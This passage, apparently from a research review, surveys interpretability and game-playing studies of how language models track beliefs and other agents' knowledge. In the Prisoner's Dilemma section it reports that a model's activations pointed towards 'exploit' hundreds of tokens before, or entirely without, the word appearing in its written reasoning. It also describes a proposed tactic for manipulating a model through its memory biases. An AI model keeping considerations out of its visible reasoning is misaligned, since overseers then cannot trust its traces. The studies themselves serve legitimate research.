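When a story also states who can see whom, for example "Bob can observe Carla's actions," the model uses a third lookback. It forms a code for this relation at the visibility sentence, and between layers 24 and 31 the later tokens use that code to retrieve something about Carla. The model can then answer questions about what Bob knows of her cup. In those layers, changing the activations of the visibility sentence and the later tokens together had an effect, but changing either alone did not, as one would expect if a pointer and its target have to match. With two characters, the researchers could not establish exactly what the model retrieves, though the results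 fit Carla's ordering ID.

The researchers found similar results in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and in Llama-3.1-405B, so the mechanism isn't limited to small models. They analysed only stories that the models answered correctly. The main stories contain no false beliefs, because nobody changes a drink after someone has poured it. Carla either knows what is in a container or doesn't, and "What did Carla put in the cup?" would have the same answer as the question about her belief. The lookbacks show how a model connects people, things and facts, which it must do to follow a false belief, but they don't show what happens when the belief and the facts disagree.

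### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied that disagreement, and asked whether a model treats an outdated belief differently from any other outdated record. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B and used three kinds of problem:

- In the belief stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner later drives it to Juniper Lane. Alice either misses the move or watches it. Where would she go to find the truck?
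- In the photograph stories, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after the move. Where does the photograph show the truck?
- In the code problems, a program contains a list `a` and either the line `b = a.copy()`, which makes a separate copy, or `b = a`, which makes `b` another name for the same list. The program then changes an element of `a`. What is that element in `b`?

The belief of someone who missed an object being moved, a photograph taken before a change and a list copied before an update all preserve the old value. The researchers call this divergence because the record no longer matches the current state of the world. Photographs and lists have no minds, so a mechanism that handles all three cases cannot depend on anything specific to minds.

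The team wanted to know which of the model's 1,920 attention heads (48 layers with 40 heads each) detect divergence and which supply the answer. They ran the model on pairs of prompts, a source and a target, and replaced one head's output in the target run with its output from the source run. Everything else in the target run stayed as it was until that head. The pairs isolate different properties:

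| What differs | Source story | Target story |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence only | Truck goes from Juniper to Elm while Alice watches (she thinks Elm) | Truck goes from Elm to Juniper and she misses it (she thinks Elm) |
| Answer only | Truck goes from Juniper to Elm and she misses it (she thinks Juniper) | Truck goes from Elm to Juniper and she misses it (she thinks Elm) |
| Both | Truck goes from Elm to Juniper while Alice watches (she thinks Juniper) | Truck goes from Elm to Juniper and she misses it (she thinks Elm) |

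In each of these examples, the correct answer to the target story is Elm, and a head that carries the property being tested should push the model towards Juniper. In the top row, both stories have the answer Elm, so a head that carries the answer would have no effect, but a head that carries "her belief is up to date" would make the model treat Alice as though she had watched the truck go to Juniper.

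The causal mediation score measures the size of the push:

*s* = (*f*(*p*\*)[causal] − *f*(*p*\*)[correct]) − (*f*(*p*)[causal] − *f*(*p*)[correct]).

Here *p* is the target prompt and *p*\* is the same prompt with one head's output replaced. "Correct" is Elm, the right answer to the target prompt, and "causal" is Juniper, the answer the replacement should produce if the hypothesis is right. The function *f* gives an answer's next-token logit, which is the raw score the network assigns to a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. The right-hand term is the model's original preference for Juniper over Elm, and the left-hand term is that preference after the replacement.

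Suppose Elm starts 4 logits ahead of Juniper, so the original preference for Juniper is −4, and the replacement reduces Elm's lead to 1. The score is then −1 − (−4) = 3. This shift multiplies the odds of Juniper against Elm by *e*³, or about 20, although Elm is still the more likely answer.

In the belief stories, the heads that scored high for divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that scored high for the answer were in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads scored high for both. The order of the layers makes sense if the model first determines whether Alice's information is out of date and then retrieves the location.

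Sahin and colleagues then tested how the two sets combine. They compared the scores of all 1,920 heads on "both" pairs with the sum of their scores on "divergence only" and "answer only" pairs. The correlation was *r* = 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. The sum fitted equally well in Gemma-2-27B, a Google model.

The fit is close, but a fairly small number of influential heads determine the correlation, because most heads have almost no effect in any condition. The match does depend on the particular heads, since shuffling them within each layer lowered the correlation to 0.45 at most. The result shows that when both properties change, each head contributes about as much as its separate contributions would predict. Because the researchers replaced one head at a time, it does not show what would happen if both groups changed together.

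### Steering beliefs with photographs

Mostly the same heads mattered for divergence in all three kinds of problem. Their scores in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with their scores in the photograph stories and at 0.87 with those in the code problems. The same heads might still do different things in each kind of problem, so the researchers tested whether a signal from one kind works in another.

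For each of the 22 divergence heads identified from the belief stories, they computed the average difference between the head's output when a record was out of date and its output when the record was current. They did this separately for beliefs, photographs and code, which gave three directions per head. They then added one of these directions to the head's output and measured how far the model moved towards the wrong answer, compared with adding a random direction of the same length.

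On belief stories, the direction from beliefs shifted the model's output by 20.9 logits, the direction from photographs by 23.2, and the direction from Python code by 15.6. Reversing the directions reversed the effect.

Directions from photographs work as well as directions from beliefs, probably because the comparison removes most of the ways they could differ. The researchers rescaled every direction to the normal length for the problem they were steering, so a photograph direction could do worse only by pointing somewhere else. If these heads write "use the old value" in roughly the same way for Alice and for a camera, either source will supply the signal. The 2.3-logit advantage for photographs means little because both shifts are enormous. Still, the parity is notable because the researchers calculated the belief direction from the same stories they tested it on, which should have given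 it an edge.

Transfer in other directions was weaker. The table shows each effect as a share of what the problem's own direction achieved.

| Problem being steered | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

All of these numbers would be near 100% if the signal were identical across the three problems. The heads seem to carry a signal that is partly shared across the problems and partly specific to each, especially for code.

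In the stories, the outdated answer is always the location mentioned first, so a head that only registered "first" or "second", much like an ordering ID, would look exactly like a divergence detector. To separate the two, Sahin and colleagues used pairs of programs in which the correct answer appeared at the same position. The heads from the belief stories still shifted the answer nearly as much as when the positions differed, so their effect doesn't depend on position alone.

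Another code experiment suggests that the signal means something closer to "this is a separate record" than to "this record is wrong". If a program copies a list and then changes only the original's second element, the copy is out of date, but its first element is still correct. When the question was about an unchanged element, the heads' outputs still reflected to some extent whether the list was a copy.

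The divergence signal seems to work partly by redirecting attention. On false-belief stories, the retrieval heads in layers 42 to 46 gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the new one. When the researchers subtracted the signal just before these layers, the heads attended more to the new location, but the model's accuracy dropped only from 96.9% to 94.2%. Adding the signal to true-belief stories had a larger effect, reducing accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%. Restoring what the heads were searching for undid 21% of the shift towards the wrong answer in the false-belief stories and 58% in the true-belief ones, so the signal must also affect the answer in other ways.

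### Where a belief is stored and how the model selects it

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, also find that models separate the content of a belief from the decision to use it. They used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and searched for small sets of directions in the activations that control the answer when swapped between two runs. They tested versions of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

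The directions that controlled the model's answer about what colour Anna believed the cup was also controlled its answer about the cup's real colour, with 87 to 95% of the effect. The model thus seems to store both colours in the same format, which the researchers call a value slot. A linear probe could perfectly distinguish colour words in the sentence about Anna from those in the sentence about reality, but the directions that controlled the answer did not separate the two.

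The distinction matters at the end of the question, in what Steele and colleagues call a router. Given the words "The cup is", a model normally answers with the real colour, red. When they copied in the router's activations from a text about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour, the model answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never the colour from the other text. The copied activations switched the model to Anna's point of view without carrying over the other text's content.

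Steele and colleagues also found that the switch to belief and the switch to reality use nearly unrelated directions, whereas Sahin and colleagues could push answers both ways with a single direction and its reverse. These results need not conflict, because the studies varied different things. Steele and colleagues changed whose version of the facts the question asked for, while Sahin and colleagues always asked about Alice and changed whether her version was out of date. A model may well need one signal to pick out Alice and another to indicate that she missed the move.

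*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion paper, tested whether the router is specific to belief. It replaced Anna's belief with other contexts that can differ from present reality, such as a painting, a film, the past or a hypothetical situation. Directions that controlled the answer for one kind of context also controlled it for the others, and belief did not stand out from the rest.

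That evidence comes from models with about three billion parameters. In the first paper, models of this size couldn't reliably infer a belief from what a character had seen. They did poorly, or their accuracy depended on which event came last. In the companion paper, the text states the belief, so the model doesn't have to infer it. The paper therefore shows that a small model handles "Anna believes the cup is blue" much as it handles "In the painting, the cup is blue".

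### No theory of mind, or one built from general parts?

One argument against theory of mind in language models is that if a model answers questions about Alice with a mechanism that works equally well for a photograph, it is apparently passing the test without treating her as someone with a mind. The contrast with people seems to support this argument. Brain-imaging studies have found that a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, and many researchers regard it as part of a system dedicated to thinking about minds, though some dispute this.

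Almost any system that solves false-belief tasks needs some way to keep an old value and use it in place of the current one. This mechanism can be general-purpose and still be part of a theory of mind. Whether the whole process counts as a theory of mind depends on how the model decides that a belief is out of date and what it then does with that belief.

The three kinds of problem differ most in the first of these. A photograph is out of date if the photographer took it before the move, and a list is out of date if the program copied it before the change. Alice's belief is out of date if she didn't see the move and nobody told her about it. To set the divergence signal correctly in her case, the model has to account for the fact that people learn about events by seeing them or hearing about them. Sahin and colleagues replaced activations only at the last token, and the model may have done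 much of this processing before then. A mechanism specific to beliefs could operate earlier, and they say their results do not rule one out.

Steele and colleagues found that inferring a belief takes an extra step. When they changed which of two painters a character had watched, Qwen2.5-7B's answer about the character's belief changed in 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about what the character could see made no difference. The visibility lookback could plausibly be this extra step, but nobody has compared it with how a model infers when a photograph was taken.

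A theory of mind should combine a person's beliefs with what the person wants. The comparison with photographs can't test this because photographs have no desires. None of these experiments varied a character's desires separately from their beliefs while tracing the mechanism. Second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about someone else's beliefs, are almost as unexplored. Steele and colleagues have preliminary evidence from single models that these nested beliefs reuse the same value slot but have a separate router.

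Damaging the network provides weaker evidence that theory of mind relies on general-purpose parts. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) identified a very small set of parameters that theory-of-mind performance depends on. Disturbing them also affected the models' ability to locate information in a text and to understand language. This is consistent with these abilities sharing parts of the network, but a model that can no longer follow a text will fail a false-belief task whether it normally uses shared or specialized parts to solve it.

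On balance, the evidence suggests that models use general-purpose components to store a belief and to select it over reality. It is still unclear whether they also have a dedicated way of inferring beliefs, or a unified theory that connects beliefs with desires and actions. Reliance on general-purpose components could also help explain why some test scores are fragile. In the story where Lin moves Adu's flower from a chest to a suitcase, the divergence heads may respond to the familiar sequence of leaving, moving and returning, even though Adu will see the flower at once. Researchers could test this by measuring those heads while a model reads the story.

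A general mechanism might be quite suitable for tracking what a peer model believes, because the old path in the coding agent's context is much more like a copied Python list than a human memory. The hard part is finding out that the copy is out of date. These stories state explicitly what Alice saw, whereas the cleanup agent may have to infer from a log, or from the coding agent's behaviour, whether a notice has arrived.

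All the models in these experiments read short texts about characters, and none had to act on what it inferred. Van Duijn and colleagues propose changing a model's internal representation of another player's belief during a game such as Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints. If the model's hints changed to match, this would show that it uses the representation even when no question prompts it to. To their knowledge, nobody has done this.

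## How models infer what another model knows and how it will play

A model working with a peer has to notice that the peer's knowledge matters, work out what the peer knows, and choose an action that fits that knowledge. Researchers mostly study this with games, where the rules fix what each player can know and the score shows how well each choice worked.

### Choosing the same word as a peer

Suppose two players see the same list of words and win only if they pick the same one, without communicating. Each has to look for a word that the other will also find obvious, which game theorists call a Schelling point. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, turned this into a test of theory of mind, the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. They give each model a profession and a list of four words. In one scenario, Player 1 is a tailor, Player 2 is a surgeon, and the words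 are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on who knows whose profession:

| Condition | Who knows what | Expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Each player knows the other's profession | stitches |
| Asymmetric | The tailor knows the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | scalpel |
| Zero knowledge | Neither player knows the other's profession | bicycle |

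In the symmetric condition, a model can find "stitches", the one word that suits both jobs, by association alone. The asymmetric condition takes more thought because only the tailor knows both jobs. "Fabric" is a poor choice for the tailor, since the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. "Stitches" is not much better, since it stands out only to someone who knows both jobs. The prompt also tells the surgeon that the other player knows the surgeon's job, so the surgeon can expect that player to choose "scalpel". In the zero-knowledge condition, both players should ignore their own jobs and choose the word unrelated to either.

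Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, eight of Google's open-weight Gemma models, and four other open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model played with a copy of itself in ten scenarios, under three conditions and with three prompts, for a total of 90 games per model and 1,260 overall. In one prompt, the researchers asked only for a choice. In another, they asked the model to think step by step. In the third, the theory-of-mind prompt, they asked it to think about what the other player would do, given what each player knew about the other.

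Gemini 3.1 Pro converged on the expected word in nearly every symmetric and asymmetric game, whichever prompt it received. Most other models missed the expected word in more than half of their symmetric games and typically found it in 20 to 30% of asymmetric games. The mistake in asymmetric games was usually made by Player 1, the tailor, who would choose "fabric" or "stitches" as if the surgeon knew about the tailor.

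Zero knowledge was the hardest condition. Almost every model failed without the theory-of-mind prompt, and most reached only 10 to 30% with it. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled until it got that prompt. The prompts had less consistent effects in the other conditions. Asking for any kind of reasoning tended to reduce the often lucky matches on unexpected words, but it increased matches on the expected word only for the most capable models.

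### Why the players miss each other

The reasoning traces help explain the failures. In one asymmetric game, a model playing the tailor wrote that the surgeon knew it was a tailor, which contradicted its prompt, and chose "fabric". Models in that condition most often erred by misjudging what the other player knew or failing to consider it. They rarely made mistakes about what they knew themselves.

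With zero knowledge, models most often erred by treating their own associations as universal. One model explained that fabric is the essence of tailoring and never considered that the other player might not be a tailor. Errors were rarer in the symmetric condition, where some models instead invented a goal, such as being original. One rejected "scalpel" and "stitches" as too obvious, although the game calls for an obvious word.

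Weaker models wrote about the other player's mind when prompted to, but what they wrote often contradicted the facts they had. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B consistently avoided this. In many games, both players tracked each other's knowledge correctly but still chose different words, which suggests they had literal theory of mind but not functional theory of mind.

These results come from a pilot study with only ten games for each combination of model, condition and prompt, so a rate of 20% means two matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only frontier model in the study. It also labelled the errors in the traces, including its own, and the researchers did not formally check its labels against human ones.

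The expected words are also debatable. A surgeon who reads "fabric" next to "scalpel" and "stitches" might guess that the other player works with cloth, which would make "stitches" a sensible choice even with zero knowledge. Two players can also match without thinking about knowledge. If both always chose the alphabetically first word, they would win every game, and with zero knowledge they would choose the expected word in six of the ten scenarios. Rocca and colleagues count matches on other words as accidental, so this pair would get little credit for winning. The low scores therefore partly measure how often models reason the way the researchers expected. The mistakes in the traces are stronger evidence of a problem, because a tailor who claims that the surgeon knows about the tailoring is wrong however the game is interpreted.

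### What a model can infer from a peer's moves

In the word game, the prompt says outright what the other player knows. A peer's strategy is harder to pin down, since the model sees only its moves. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used three kinds of game in which players have to infer something hidden:

- In the repeated two-action games, both players choose A or B at the same time. The prompt lists the points for each combination and the history of play. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate.
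- In Generalized Kuhn Poker, three models each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among the remaining players wins, and nobody sees the other cards.
- In The Chameleon, three of four models know a secret word and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each gives a one-word clue. The others then try to identify the chameleon, who tries to blend in and guess the word.

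Sobotka and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, using prompts that asked only for a move. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last token before the move, and separately asked the models to state their beliefs. For four of the five hidden quantities, the belief decoded from the activations was more accurate than the stated one. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they used a cruder, untrained readout.

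The comparison is not quite even, because in the two-action games the probe learned from about 2,600 games labelled with the right answers, while the model had to answer without any such practice. The probe might also do the inference itself, using facts that the activations merely copy from the prompt. To check this, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the facts in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which takes little more than counting. It did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone) or at telling which of two types the opponent was, so the network must have done some of the inference for those two tasks.

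The opponent's type became harder to identify as the task required more steps. In the easiest version, the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A, and the probes identified the type more than 75% of the time in the larger models. In a harder version, each type had different probabilities for "red" and "blue" rounds, and accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to derive the probabilities itself, and accuracy was sometimes close to chance.

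Sobotka and colleagues measured how often the models chose the best action against the opponent's true type. In the hardest version, Llama did so 94% of the time and Qwen 86%, both higher than in the easiest version. The models may have responded directly to the history and payoffs without working out a type. So good play doesn't prove that a model has identified its opponent, just as a correct prediction about Sally doesn't prove that a model attributes a belief to her.

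### How the picture of a peer goes stale

At round 15 of a two-action game, Llama 3.1 70B represents some of the opponent's 14 earlier moves more clearly than others. Probes learned to read the first and most recent moves after about 20 passes through the training data, but took longest to learn those from the middle of the game. People show a similar pattern when they recall a list, which psychologists call primacy and recency effects.

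Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end. The attack is plausible, but they did not try it, and a move that is hard for a probe to learn could still influence the model's choice.

They also tested whether models revise their beliefs by the right amount. Suppose the opponent is one of two types, one of which plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, and the model starts out thinking that both are equally likely. If the opponent plays A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the 28% type by 0.28/0.63, or 4/9. Its probability should drop from 50% to 31%. In general, after a move *a*, the log-odds of type *z* against type *z′* should change by

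Λ(*z*, *z′*) = log [π<sub>*z*</sub>(*a*) / π<sub>*z′*</sub>(*a*)],

where π<sub>*z*</sub>(*a*) is the probability that type *z* makes that move. The researchers compared this with the change in the model's internal or verbal belief. The correlation between the two, which they call the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, measures how closely the changes track the evidence. The slope of the fitted line shows whether the belief moves far enough. With a slope of 0.5, the probability in the example would fall only to 40%.

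Llama's first internal updates were about the right size, but later ones were too small. The correlation for internal beliefs fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 in the two-action games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Verbal beliefs also became less coherent, so the probes alone don't explain the decline. A model like this would be slow to update its beliefs when a long-standing partner changed its behaviour.

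### From belief to action

An accurate belief about a peer is only useful if the model acts on it. Suppose playing A earns 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while playing B always earns 5. Against an opponent who plays A 60% of the time, A earns 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 on average, so A is the best response.

Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to each internal belief and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. In the two-action games, the best response did better about 95% of the time for all three models. Llama's own play closed 34% of the gap between random and perfect play. Best responses to its internal beliefs would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

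The 95% figure is easy to overinterpret. The researchers compared the best response with the probabilities a model gives to both actions, so a model that gives the better action a 90% probability still counts as earning less than it could. They report that the conclusion holds when they count only the model's most probable action. A more serious problem is that many of these games don't require a belief about the opponent. The payoffs are random, so A and B are equally likely to be the better reply to each of the opponent's two moves. In about half of the games, the same action is therefore better against both moves. In their sample prompt, for example, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so a model that chooses A has made a mistake in comparing the payoffs, whatever it believes about its opponent.

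A preference for the letter A explains some of the bad choices. When the best action was A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but when the best action was B, the probability it gave B was much lower and varied widely. Llama still favored the letter A when the researchers listed B first.

Steering tested more directly whether the models use their internal beliefs. The researchers pushed a model's activations towards a belief, such as that the opponent mostly plays B, and checked whether its play moved closer to how it plays against such an opponent. In the two-action games, it did in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. In poker, gpt-oss stayed near 50%. All models stayed near 50% in The Chameleon, probably because the readout was cruder. The models may be bad at converting beliefs into actions, or the probe may have found only part of what they use to decide. The researchers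 treat both as versions of the same failure, since in either case the accurate information is available when the model chooses.

Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed the models' play much more than steering did and reduced their preference for A. But it did not consistently raise payoffs, so a model can evidently use a belief and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Newer models do better on much of this. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, stated more accurate beliefs in almost every test, kept their updates coherent for longer and mostly stopped favoring one letter. For GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, the gap between belief and action nearly closed in two-action games but returned in three-action games. Acting on its stated beliefs would have raised its payoffs in only 8.5% of the two-action games, compared with 28.1% of the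 three-action games.

### Mistaking a reaction for a character trait

The opponents in those two-action games never respond to what the model does. Many real peers do, so their past moves depend partly on the model's own. The standard setting for studying this is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

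*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played alongside classic strategies such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The models gave a reason for each of almost 32,000 moves. Two language models coded a 10% sample of these reasons for hypotheses about the type of opponent faced, and their codings agreed well. The paper reports abundant evidence that the models considered their opponents' behaviour and adjusted to it, Gemini most of all.

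In one of their examples, such reasoning went wrong when Gemini played against a generous version of tit for tat, which forgives about one defection in ten. On the fourth move, Gemini noted that the opponent had cooperated once and defected twice, concluded that it would probably defect again, and defected. But generous tit for tat defects only after the other player has defected, so both defections must have been responses to Gemini's own. Gemini described them as a tendency of the opponent.

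Stated reasons may also have little to do with how a model decides. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the reasoning does matter, because behaviour changed with the conditions. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 2% of the time, down from 85% when the chance was 10%. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time in the short games and died out. Gemini's drop in cooperation is good evidence that it took the length of the game into account, but weak evidence that it understood whom it was playing.

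In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, play 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed strategies. One of these, grim trigger, cooperates until the model first defects and then defects forever. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers interrupted it to ask which strategy the opponent was using and what the model would do. The table shows its answers before and after it reasoned.

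| Opponent | Identified correctly | Probability of the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Plays at random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit for tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Before reasoning, the model already recognised an opponent who always defects, but it gave the best reply a probability of only 34%. Reasoning linked this belief to its choice of move. Across all five opponents, the model's belief about its opponent tended to change before its intended move did, and it usually settled on a move only at the very end of the reasoning trace.

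A correct belief about the opponent's strategy mattered most when the best reply was to cooperate. Against an opponent that plays at random, the best reply is to defect every time, which a model does anyway when it is unsure. The model therefore played well against this opponent while naming the right strategy only a quarter of the time. The high score against grim trigger probably overstates how well the model played, for a similar reason. Once the model has provoked grim trigger by defecting, the best reply is to keep defecting, but the model has already lost the larger rewards of cooperation.

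Tit for tat was the only opponent against which a wrong belief hurt the model's results and reasoning made it play worse. The model starts to defect, tit for tat defects in return, and eventually the visible history, which covers only the last ten rounds, contains only mutual defection. The model then concludes more and more often that its opponent always defects. In 95% of the rounds where its final answer was wrong, it had given the right answer earlier in its reasoning.

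The model is not simply misreading the evidence here. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit for tat looks exactly like an opponent who always defects, and no amount of reasoning about the history can separate them. An experiment could. The prompt gives each round a 70% chance of leading to another, so a player who keeps defecting can expect 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … ≈ 3.3 more points. Suppose the player instead cooperates once, defects in the next round and watches whether the opponent returned the favour. If the opponent always defects, this costs 1 point. If it plays tit for tat, the player gets 0 now and 5 in the next round, and can then restore cooperation, which is worth 7 points from that moment. That makes

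0 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.49 × 7 ≈ 6.9

points in total, or 3.6 more than defecting. The test is worth its price as long as the player thinks there is more than about a 22% chance of tit for tat. The model rarely seems to have made use of this. As the games went on, its traces expressed less and less doubt, whether or not it was right about the opponent.

The model's activations also suggested concerns that it wrote down only later or not at all. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a technique that estimates which words a given activation is pushing the model towards. In about three quarters of rounds, the technique found words such as "exploit" that never appeared in the reasoning trace. In one round against tit for tat, it found them 605 tokens before the model first wrote about exploitation, and the model went on to drop its correct hypothesis and defect.

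### How far ahead models and people think

The other model may also be predicting what the first will do. In rock-paper-scissors, if your opponent tends to play rock, you can play paper. A better opponent will expect paper and play scissors, and against that opponent you should play rock. To win, you need to reason exactly one step further than your opponent.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on this skill by having them play a version of rock-paper-scissors against computer algorithms. Each algorithm reasoned at one of three depths, and each game lasted 40 rounds. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every depth. As the opponent became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and a DeepSeek chat model did much worse, but GPT-5 did better.

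To find out why, the researchers fitted the choices with a cognitive model that estimates, round by round, how deeply a player thinks the opponent is reasoning. By this measure, GPT-5 stayed one step ahead of all three opponents, while people and DeepSeek clearly did so only against the simplest one. These estimates are uncertain, because in almost half of the rounds no single depth was clearly the most likely. Players who adapted correctly more often did not score reliably higher. The conditions also differed, since people had three seconds per move and the models received the history of the game as text.

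In another game, players acted as an employee who chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that took the employee's expectations into account. GPT-5 did about as well as people, earning 0.53 points per round to their 0.55. GPT-4.1 earned 0.37, because it shirked in 95% of rounds and the algorithm learned to predict this. When prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, GPT-4.1 earned 0.56.

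The same instruction also helped DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash, although DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, so part of the benefit must have come from something other than accurate prediction. Making a prediction each round probably stopped the models from repeating one move, since groups that switched more often earned more. Llama also played well against opponents it could not identify, so a higher score is weak evidence that a model understands the other player better.

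### Predicting an agent nobody has seen before

The opponents so far have been fixed strategies, simple algorithms or copies of the same model. A buying agent that meets an unknown selling agent has a harder problem, because it cannot see which model, prompt or hand-written rules produce the seller's messages. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, tested how well an unknown agent's decisions can be predicted from a handful of earlier games.

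The agents being predicted came from a university hackathon in December 2025, where 34 teams built 91 agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. The agents bargained over how to split a sum of money or negotiated the price of an item, and sent a written message with each offer. The predictor received up to 16 of an agent's previous games, then predicted either whether the agent would accept the current offer or what it would offer next.

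The most obvious method is to give all of this information to a capable language model and ask it to predict the agent's next decision. Shapira and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their own method puts each decision in a row of a table, with columns for the state of the game and the dialogue. A statistical model for tables then predicts the next decision from the agent's previous games and up to 3,000 decisions by 13 other language models.

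They also added columns from an "observer", a language model with only one or two billion parameters that reads the current game. They asked the observer what the agent would do, but discarded its answer and kept some of its activations. The table below gives the results for accepting or rejecting offers after 16 games. The score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing would score 0.5.

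| Method | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash directly | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Table with game state and dialogue | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Same table with the observer's activations | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The full method beats the direct question by 6 or 7 points. About 2 of these come from the table, which draws on thousands of decisions that Gemini did not see, and the other 4 or 5 come from the activations. The fairest test of whether a model's activations hold more information than its answers takes both from the same model. When Shapira and colleagues added the observer's own probabilities of acceptance to the table instead of its activations, the predictions were consistently worse. This fits Sobotka and colleagues' finding that internal beliefs tend to be more accurate than verbal ones. Both studies needed a trained predictor to extract the extra information.

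Results were more mixed for predicting the size of the next offer. In bargaining over $10,000, using the activations reduced the typical error from $552 to $473. In price negotiations, it made no clear difference because earlier offers already predicted the next one well. In bargaining, Gemini's direct answers were less accurate than always guessing the average offer.

Good predictions of this kind require little understanding of the other agent's mind. The observer never sees the agent's earlier games, so its activations can carry information about the situation but not about what is particular to this agent. That information comes from linking the rows of the table that belong to the same agent. When the researchers removed that link, the score for predicting whether an agent would accept or reject an offer fell from 0.83 to 0.78 in bargaining, but only from 0.83 to 0.82 in negotiation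 with the same observer. Removing the state of the game lowered the negotiation score to 0.62. The current terms were therefore far more useful than the agent's identity for predicting whether one of these agents would accept a price.

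## Changing one model's picture of another through prompts

A model that overlooks what its peer knows may only need a reminder. If the cleanup agent is about to move the coding agent's file, its prompt could tell it that the other agent is a copy of itself, ask it to list what that agent has seen, ask it to consider what that agent expects it to do, or state that the agent still has the old path. In order, these prompts address who the peer is, whose viewpoint the model takes, how deeply it reasons about the peer, and what the peer believes. Any of them can change what a model writes about its peer, but it is harder to show that the model then predicts its peer more accurately or that the two work together better.

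### Telling a model who it is playing against

In one well-known game, every player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average guess. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33.3. A player who expects everyone to work that out should guess two thirds of 33.3, which is 22.2, and one who expects everyone to get that far should guess 14.8. After *k* steps of this reasoning the guess is

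50 × (2/3)<sup>*k*</sup>,

which shrinks towards 0, the game's equilibrium. Against real opponents, however, the right guess depends on how many steps they take.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave this game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three prompts differed only in whether the opponents were humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times. The table shows the median guesses of six of the models.

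| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| o1 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

A few words about the opponent moved GPT-5 from about two steps of reasoning to the equilibrium. Twelve of the models had a median of 0 in both AI conditions and a nonzero median against humans.

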